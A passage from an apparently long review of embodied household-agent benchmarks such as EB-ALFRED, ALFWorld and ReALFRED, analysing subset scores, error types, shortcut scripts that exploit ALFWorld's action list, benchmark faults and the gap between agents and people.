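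None of these agents uses a leading model from late 2026, so the table may understate what agents can now do. EB-ALFRED also has no human score, so these figures cannot be used to calculate a gap between agents and people.

### Has the penalty for long tasks shrunk?

Subtracting an agent's base score from its other scores shows which kinds of task are harder for it. The table lists these differences for GPT-4o and for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model that Gu and colleagues tested without stored advice. It also includes RoboAgent and the small Qwen model from Singhi and colleagues, without its checker. Both were trained on ALFRED.

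| Agent | Base score | Common sense | Complex instruction | Spatial awareness | Visual appearance | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | −10 | +4 | −12 | −18 | −10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60% | −2 | −2 | −12 | −18 | +2 |
| RoboAgent | 72% | −24 | −8 | −12 | +6 | +8 |
| Small trained Qwen model | 62% | −22 | −4 | −28 | −14 | −40 |

Each subset has 50 tasks, so the difference between two scores has a sampling error of about 19 points either way. All but four of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

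On EB-ALFRED, the drop in score from base tasks to long tasks seems to have shrunk for capable agents. GPT-4o scored 10 points lower on long tasks than on base tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 points lower, whereas Qwen3.6 and RoboAgent scored slightly higher on long tasks. The change had begun by 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70% on long tasks and 68% on base tasks.

Small trained models can still do much worse on long tasks than on base tasks. Singhi and colleagues' model scored about the same as GPT-4o and Qwen3.6 on base tasks but completed only 22% of the long ones. Adding the checker raised that to 34%. Pan and colleagues' model scored 78% on base tasks and 62% on long ones.

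The results differ on EB-Habitat, another part of EmbodiedBench, where the newer models' scores dropped more on long tasks than GPT-4o's did. Agents there also use ready-made skills, but they can travel only to furniture, so they may have to visit several places to find an object. GPT-4o scored 86% on base tasks and 64% on long ones. Qwen3.6 fell from 90% to 40%, and GPT-5.2 apparently fell from 80% to 18% in *EmbodiSkill* (2026).

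Length is probably not the whole explanation. Qwen3.6 scored 90% on EB-Habitat's base tasks, 40% on its long tasks, and between 34% and 52% on the other four subsets, so only the base score was unusual. Searching also uses up steps, and both environments limit an episode to 30 steps.

Gu and colleagues raised Qwen3.6's score on EB-Habitat's long tasks from 40% to 70% by giving it stored advice. Each piece of advice covers one subgoal, such as picking up a hammer, and states when it applies and what result to expect. Retrieving the most similar advice brought the score to 46%. Checking first that the advice applied raised it to 58%, while checking only the result left it at 40%. Making both checks gave 70%. The model could evidently carry out many of the steps but needed help choosing a suitable next step and confirming that the last one had worked.

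### What else differs between the subsets

A low score on the spatial subset doesn't prove that an agent has trouble with spatial language, because every agent attempts the same 50 tasks and those tasks may be harder for some other reason. The tasks underlying the complex-instruction subset, for example, may be easier than the base tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored four points higher on that subset, and the irrelevant text in its instructions is unlikely to have helped them.

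The base subset also has hard tasks. In the published responses to Yang and colleagues' benchmark, no model completed the instruction "Put a pan with an apple in it in the fridge". Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to pick up the pan and then the apple, but the simulator lets the agent hold only one object at a time. The instruction is short and names every object, so the difficulty lies in planning around that rule. Without a human trial, we also can't rule out a fault in the task.

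A better test would word the same task in two ways, for instance "take the mug" and "take the object beside the toaster". LangR, the benchmark on which EB-Habitat is based, comes closer to this because some of its test sets mainly change the wording of familiar kinds of task. Singhi and colleagues' trained model, without its checker, completed 98% of tasks with simple rephrasings, 85% with irrelevant text added, and 59% when the instruction referred to objects by description. It completed only 25% in a set that required moving more objects than in training.

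### Agents without eyes

Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without images. Its success rate on EB-ALFRED rose from 56.3% to 58.0%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 24.0% to 31.3%. GPT-4o even improved on the visual-appearance tasks, from 46% to 52%, although it could no longer see colours or shapes. It still had the list of possible actions, which names the objects, and could go straight to any object listed. It could apparently often guess from the names which object the instruction meant.

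Written information mattered more. On the base subset, removing messages about failed actions lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by eight. Without the usual ten worked examples, success fell to around 40%.

Images mattered much more when the agent had to control its own movements. In EB-Navigation, where the agent moves through AI2-THOR by small steps and turns, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.7% to 17.4% without images, and from 55% to zero on long tasks. In EB-Manipulation, where the model controls a robot arm, its success rate fell from 28.9% to 16.2%.

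Yang and colleagues' error analysis follows the same pattern. They examined ten of GPT-4o's failures from each subset of EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation, 110 in total:

| Error | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 55% | 44% |
| Reasoning | 41% | Not stated, about 23% |
| Perception | 4% | 33% |

In EB-ALFRED, the most common planning errors were missing steps and invalid actions. In 13% of cases, the model stopped because it misidentified the task as complete. Perception errors made up only two or three of the 60 EB-ALFRED failures. Ten of the 60 came from the visual-appearance subset, so most of those ten must have been labeled as other kinds of error.

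EB-ALFRED is a weak test of how well a model sees. GPT-4o made few perception errors there because the task required little visual skill, but it often misidentified objects when it had to guide a robot arm to them.

### Planning in four parts

The *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) removes vision entirely and divides planning into separate problems. It has 438 household tasks in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, which language models receive as text. For an order to put a washed mug in the coffee machine, the four problems would look roughly like this:

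1. **Goal interpretation.** Turn the order into conditions that software can check: the mug is clean, and it is in the coffee machine.
2. **Subgoal decomposition.** List the states to reach on the way, such as having the mug in the sink.
3. **Action sequencing.** Write the commands that achieve the goal, in an order the simulator can execute.
4. **Transition modelling.** State what each action requires and what it changes. Washing might require the mug to be in the sink, and it makes the mug clean.

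The benchmark sorts mistakes by type. A model may invent an object or an action, try something the object doesn't allow (such as opening a mug), or leave out, add or misorder steps. Sorting mistakes this way separates errors that a single success rate would combine. If a model writes a good action sequence for the wrong goal, for example, an engineer should work on its language understanding first.

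Scores on the four problems can't simply be combined to predict how a model will perform in a whole episode. A model that misstates the effect of washing a mug in a written test may correct itself once it sees the clean mug, and one that writes a perfect plan may lose track of it halfway through. Text-only planning tests have also become less useful for comparing the best models. In the Embodied Agent Arena, GPT-6 Astra failed only one of the VirtualHome tasks, which require symbolic commands, but more than a quarter of those from ALFRED and ALFWorld.

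### Recognising objects and recognising success

Bang and colleagues tested models on separate skills using material from ALFRED. Their scores for three models from 2025 show large differences between skills:

| Skill | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the main goal is complete | 92.2% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| Recognising that a subgoal is complete | 73.8% | 80.2% | 65.8% |
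| Object grounding | 51.5% | 63.5% | 38.1% |
| Object detection | 24.3% | 60.8% | 1.5% |
| Identifying an action and its target | 28.9% | 31.1% | 62.6% |

The models were much better at recognising a completed task than at locating objects. Claude scored only 1.5% for detection, but it had the highest score for identifying an action and its target, which also requires a correct box around the object, so the low detection score can't mean that it hardly sees any objects. Some of the low scores probably reflect trouble with the required answer format. An agent that acts through named skills, as in EB-ALFRED, never has to draw a box, so this weakness wouldn't affect it. In ALFRED itself, where the agent has to outline its target, the weakness could determine whether the agent succeeds.

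### Questions that people find easy

Tests with questions about images or rooms can compare people and models without involving physical control. In EmbodiedEval, Qwen3.8-27B trailed people by 35 points on questions about indoor scenes, even with EmbodiedBrain's maps and tools, and by 55 points on tasks that required changing something in the room. Both kinds of task require looking around, so the gap is probably 20 points wider on the second kind largely because the model has difficulty acting and keeping track of the results.

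Stronger models now do very well on simple questions when someone supplies the images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

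Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. That percentage depends on the mix of questions, so it may not hold for failures in household tasks. The drop in consistency may be more relevant to a household agent, which has to interpret dozens of images in an episode. If the agent had an independent 3% chance of misreading each image, it would read 20 images without a mistake only 54% of the time, although many mistakes would do no harm.

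### When a weak skill makes little difference

Pan and colleagues connected an isolated skill to whole tasks more directly. They took successful robot episodes from a simulator, introduced one fault at a time, such as closing the gripper too high, and replayed the affected step. A model then had to classify the step as a success or failure, explain any failure, choose the next subtask, and describe how to carry it out.

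GPT-5.5 judged success correctly in 53% of navigation cases and 58% of handling cases, which may be little better than guessing yes or no. It identified the cause in about 40% of cases. The model that Pan and colleagues trained, which has about eight billion parameters, judged success correctly in 80% of navigation cases and 81% of handling cases, and identified the cause in 58% and 55%.

GPT-5.5's judgments probably understate its ability. It chose the right next subtask in 73% of navigation cases, and that choice depends on whether the previous step had worked. The trained model also had an advantage because its training used the test's answer format.

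Pan and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 write programs to control a robot. It corrected its own mistakes in one version and received the trained model's diagnoses in the other. In the four OmniBehavior conditions, which cover navigation and handling, the average success rate was 65% in both versions. In six sets of tabletop tasks, the diagnoses raised the average from 65% to 72%. An improvement of more than 20 points in judging success thus produced no average gain in one environment and a gain of about six points in the other.

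Diagnosing failed actions can help weaker models. In a separate experiment on EB-ALFRED, telling three small models why an action had failed raised their success rates by four to seven percentage points. Repeating only that it had failed helped little. How much a skill helps therefore depends on what else the agent can do, including whether it can recover by trying something different.

*Embodied First Exam* tested this second possibility by varying what information a coding agent had and whether it could restart. Its core set has 456 difficult robot tasks, from household activities to soccer. On the 391 tasks with both versions, GPT-6 Astra completed 77% when it had the simulator's full state and unlimited restarts, but 30% when it had only sensor readings and, in most tasks, no restarts.

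Further runs tested the two kinds of help separately. Restarts helped Astra more than exact information about the objects, including their locations, and having both closed most of the gap. In steps that required precision, restarts helped but exact information alone didn't.

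## Whether a high score shows the skill it seems to show

In ALFWorld, the text version of ALFRED's tasks, trained agents now complete more than 90% of games in unfamiliar rooms. People completed 91% of tasks in ALFRED's own unfamiliar rooms. These similar scores don't necessarily show that the gap has closed, because a script that Chen and Chen published in November 2026 completes all 134 of ALFWorld's unseen games while checking only one fact at each place it visits. They found out what ALFWorld scores depend on by changing what the benchmark gives the agent and running the games again.

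### A script that checks one fact per stop

The script, called Patrol, starts with a count of where each kind of object lay in the training games. Given the order "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet", it visits the kinds of furniture that most often held bowls. At each stop it opens anything closed and checks whether a bowl is there. In one unseen game it tried cabinets 6 and 5, found a bowl in cabinet 4, ran a fixed sequence (take, clean, place) and finished in ten steps.

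Patrol needed 9.7 steps on average in the unseen games. It also completed 138 of the 140 games in seen rooms. ALFWorld's own expert program, which has privileged information about the game state, completed 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones. Patrol's two failures had unusual causes. In one, the ladle was on the dining table, which the script ranked behind 27 cabinets. In the other, the missing CDs were on a desk that shared a location with the drawer where the script stood, so the command to go to the desk did nothing.

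A version of Patrol that never read the room descriptions also completed every unseen game. It read only the list of admissible actions that ALFWorld can give the agent at every step, where "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only when the bowl is there to take. When Chen and Chen added false entries so that the list offered a bowl at every stop, this version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that read the descriptions stayed at 100%.

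An agent can get a perfect score on ALFWorld by recognising an object's name, knowing where such objects usually are and following a fixed sequence for each type of task. A high score still reflects some skill, since Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, completed only 18.7% of the unseen games without any training on ALFWorld.

### What a trained agent reads

Chen and Chen built LOOKOUT, a set of tests to find out which information an agent uses. They ran it on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and on four agents that other researchers had trained from them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful episodes. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are three such methods. The table gives success rates in the unseen games.

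| Agent | Normal | Observations emptied | False entries in action list | Both changes | Some actions fail | False location given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B, trained with PPO | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| 1.5B, trained with GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| 1.5B, trained with GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
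| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| 7B, trained with GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The strongest agent normally completed 91.8% of the games. With every observation emptied, it still completed 74.6%, because it could tell what was at each stop from the true action list. When the list also contained false entries, its success fell to 23.9%. Either the observations or the list was enough for most games, and the normal score doesn't show which one the agent used. Using the list isn't a fault in itself, but an agent in a real kitchen wouldn't have one.

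Chen and Chen also edited the agent's input at single steps, using 6,494 prompts from 1,376 points in the games. They measured how far each edit changed the probability of the action it should affect:

responsiveness = ± [P(action | edited input) − P(action | original input)]

The sign is positive if the edit should make the action more likely and negative if the edit should make the action less likely. Suppose the researchers add a bowl to the description of an empty drawer, and the probability of "take bowl" rises from 5% to 55%. The responsiveness is then 0.50. An agent that always follows the edit scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

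The 7B agent trained with GiGPO averaged 0.50 for edits to the observation and 0.25 for edits to the list. The 1.5B agent trained with the same method averaged 0.24 and 0.44. So agents trained with the same method can rely on different sources.

### Ignored failures and false directions

The trained agents responded little to whether their actions had worked. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens.", the 7B agent's responsiveness was 0.03. In another test, each attempt to handle an object had a 30% chance of changing nothing. The agent repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still completed 87.3% of the games because it responded to the failure later, when its next action wasn't possible. This took 7.4 extra steps per episode.

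Patrol did much worse under the same conditions, completing 33.6% of games. This is about what to expect from a script that never checks its work, since three actions with a 70% chance each all succeed 34% of the time. Adding one rule, to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens.", brought it back to 100% and added fewer than two steps per game. The trained agents had mostly failed to learn this simple check.

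The 7B agent scored 26.9 points lower when it was given a false location for the object. It went to that location first in every unseen game, which is reasonable and probably what a person would do. But one wasted visit uses only a step or two out of 50, and Patrol usually finishes in about ten steps. Most of the loss probably came from what the agent did after it failed to find the object there.

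These results come from six open models of one family, none larger than seven billion parameters, with one attempt at each game. Larger models, or agents trained without the action list, may behave differently. Training also included no false entries or silently failing actions, so some of the losses may reflect unfamiliarity. Chen and Chen suggest training a control agent on altered games to test this. The result with emptied observations is harder to explain by unfamiliarity, because the agent still succeeded in most games.

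Chen and Chen also removed the list altogether, and no agent completed a game. They don't treat this as a test of perception, because the list also supplies the exact names that commands require. Without it, the 7B agent typed "coffee table 1" instead of "coffeetable 1".

ALFWorld is still a standard test of training methods. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses the same prompt templates as the agents in LOOKOUT and reports a gain of 29.2 points over GRPO in unseen rooms. The new method may well be better, but its score doesn't show whether the agent observes more or has learned the routine more reliably. The benchmarks' names add to the confusion. In its ALFWorld prompt, *WikiSkill* (2026) labels the environment "the ALFRED Embodied Environment" but supplies the action list, which ALFRED doesn't provide.

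### What the easier versions leave out

Even an ALFWorld agent that read every description carefully would be doing only part of an ALFRED task. EB-ALFRED leaves out a different part.

| Part of an ALFRED task | ALFWorld (text mode) | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images | Not needed | Partly needed, though the action list names the objects |
| Searching for small objects | Needed | "Find" does this |
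| Moving around furniture | "Go to" does this | "Find" does this |
| Outlining the target | Not needed | Not needed |
| Washing or heating in several actions | One command does this | Needed |
| Understanding free wording | Not needed | Needed |
| Coping with unfamiliar rooms | Needed in 134 of 274 games | Not tested |

Agents score much higher on ALFWorld when they receive text instead of images. Xu and colleagues tested RoboAgent in both modes without retraining it. It completed 94.0% of the unseen games from text but 77.6% of ALFWorld's tasks from images. For GPT-4o, they cite 83.6% from text and 24.0% from images. The tasks and commands are much the same in both modes, so most of the difference presumably comes from having to interpret images.

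Even ALFWorld's visual mode doesn't restore everything in ALFRED. RoboAgent's model draws a box around its target, but the simulator doesn't use the box, so a badly placed one doesn't lower the score, unlike a bad outline in ALFRED. A score above 90% from text is therefore no evidence that an agent can outline objects, and very little evidence that it can recognise them or steer around a room. ALFWorld also has no human score for comparison.

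EB-ALFRED uses rooms from ALFRED's training set, which gives agents trained on ALFRED an advantage. RoboAgent scored 67.0% there, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 67.7%. On EB-Habitat, which has different rooms and objects, RoboAgent scored 22.3% and Claude 58.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute RoboAgent's drop mainly to the unfamiliar appearance of the objects and rooms. Claude's score fell much less, so the two agents differ greatly in how well they handle unfamiliar settings, despite their nearly equal scores on EB-ALFRED.

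Some results reported as ALFRED scores also come from lighter tests. For their *AgentSpec* experiments, Chen and colleagues chose seven ALFRED tasks, one of each type, and gave the agent a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. Each extra success therefore raises the score by about 14 percentage points.

### Seven task types and seven templates

ALFRED also has a shortcut. *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) counts 2,685 task configurations in the benchmark, but all of them come from seven templates that the designers filled with different objects, furniture and rooms, so the developers of FILM could write its plans in advance.

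Using templates breaks no rule, and they don't solve the tasks by themselves, since Qian and colleagues kept FILM's templates in ESCAPE and more than doubled FILM's success rate. But we can't infer much from ESCAPE's 60.79% about whether it could plan a chore that its developers hadn't foreseen, whereas people don't need a separate template for each kind of chore.

Testing agents on new task types would show how much the templates matter. Xu and colleagues made 20 such types by combining the original seven, such as "transfer one hot tomato and one cold tomato to the side table", but used them for training. FILM's parser assigns each instruction one type, so FILM could plan to heat or cool the tomatoes, but not both. An agent that writes its own plans might manage both. Comparing the two kinds of agent on such tasks, with the same mapping and control software, would separate general planning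 from knowledge of ALFRED's design.

### When the benchmark is at fault

Errors in the instructions can also lower scores. When Xu and colleagues prepared ALFRED's training instructions, they used a language model to extract the objects each one mentioned and discarded instructions whose objects didn't match those the task required. About 15,000 of 20,000 remained, so roughly a quarter had some mismatch.

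People completed 91% of the tasks that Shridhar and colleagues gave them, so a quarter of the test instructions can hardly have made success impossible. A person can often work out what a loose description means from the room or the step-by-step instructions, and the language model may have misread some acceptable wording. Imprecise wording probably does more harm to an agent that reduces an order to a few object names, and it may explain some of the language errors that ended 19% of ESCAPE's unseen validation episodes.

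The simulators built on ALFRED add new faults. Yang and colleagues based EB-ALFRED on an earlier version, LoTa-Bench, in which the "put down" command could leave an object on top of the sink instead of inside it, so an agent could choose the correct action and still fail. They also found instructions with "potato" where the task required a tomato. They fixed such errors and rewrote unclear instructions. These changes made EB-ALFRED fairer, which is partly why it is easier than ALFRED.

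Xu and colleagues also tested whether reference solutions still worked in the newer simulators. They gave their system perfect recognition and correct actions but deliberately made its search imperfect. It completed about 16,000 of 21,000 training instructions. Some attempts failed because ALFRED's plan didn't work in the newer simulator, and others because the search ran out of steps. They don't report how many failed for each reason, so the 24% failure rate isn't an estimate of how many tasks are impossible.

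The goal check can contradict the instruction. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which describes a system for generating household tasks automatically, gives an example in which the two disagreed about all four destinations. If an agent had followed the instruction, the check would have marked every object as misplaced. Other faulty tasks had placeholder text where the instruction should have been. The system now accepts a repaired task only if the instruction, actions and goal agree, a reference solution passes, and the simulator can restore the starting state.

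Tight limits can also make an agent fail a task it would have completed with more steps. EB-ALFRED stops an episode after 30 steps, and its long tasks typically take more than 15 even for a program that knows the solution, so an agent that makes a few mistakes may run out of steps. The eight-round limit that Huang and colleagues set in the Embodied Agent Arena may have had a similar effect on the best models.

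For ALFRED, the human trial limits how much faults in the benchmark can explain. People faced similar instructions and the same goal checks, and they failed only 9% of the time, compared with 39% for ESCAPE. Even if the benchmark caused every human failure, the same faults would account for less than a quarter of ESCAPE's failures, unless agents are more vulnerable to them. ALFWorld and EB-ALFRED have no human trial from which to estimate such a limit.

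### The same tasks in scanned houses

Kim, Min and colleagues (2024), in *ReALFRED*, moved ALFRED's seven task types from single artificial rooms into 150 real houses that they had scanned in 3D. They separated the objects from the background by hand and made them usable in AI2-THOR. The average house has about 28 square metres of walkable space, compared with 11 in an ALFRED room. Many tasks require going from one room to another.

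The team retrained seven existing agents on the new houses. The table compares four of them with their published ALFRED scores.

| Agent | ALFRED, seen | ReALFRED, seen | ALFRED, unseen | ReALFRED, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | 26.81% | 14.11% | 7.65% | 0.62% |
| ABP | 44.55% | 27.44% | 15.43% | 3.54% |
| FILM | 27.67% | 8.79% | 26.49% | 2.15% |
| CAPEAM | 51.79% | 15.61% | 46.11% | 2.87% |
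| People | Not tested | Not tested | 91.0% | 85.0% |

CAPEAM completed 46.11% of ALFRED's unseen test tasks but only 2.87% of ReALFRED's. ABP, which keeps no map, did best in ReALFRED's houses. Agents with maps lost their advantage because they mark obstacles as larger than they are to avoid bumping into them. This precaution is sensible in a single room, but in a house it can make a doorway look blocked on the map. Kim, Min and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for ReALFRED* that an agent left its starting room in only 5.3% of episodes in one of the largest validation houses.

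Larger spaces don't explain all of ABP's drop in success from ALFRED to ReALFRED. ABP reached every place it needed in 84.82% of ALFRED episodes and 59.18% of ReALFRED's unseen validation episodes, where it completed 4.22% of the tasks. If only navigation had gotten worse, ABP would have completed about 11%. That estimate is rough because it uses ABP's ALFRED test score. In another experiment, ABP completed 2.6% of the tasks that needed only one room, barely more than the 2.4% it completed overall.

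The rooms' appearance also mattered. When Kim and colleagues trained ABP only on ALFRED's artificial rooms, it completed none of the single-room tasks in the scanned houses. Converting the images to resemble ALFRED's raised its success rate to 0.33%. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 306 tasks, so the improvement would be a single task.

The human score of 85% comes from a trial that copied ALFRED's, with five people doing 20 tasks each. Its Wilson interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the houses may not be harder for people than ALFRED's, although participants had trouble with narrow corridors and the limited view. Kim and colleagues report a margin of ±3.54 points. If that is the standard deviation across the five people, each of them scored between 80% and 90%, which suggests that no participant did very badly.

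The best agent on ReALFRED scored 81 points below people, compared with 45 points below for CAPEAM on ALFRED. Both figures are for agents published by 2023. Nobody appears to have published a ReALFRED score for EPO, ESCAPE or the general-purpose models of 2026, so it is unknown how much of the later progress on ALFRED would carry over to a whole house.
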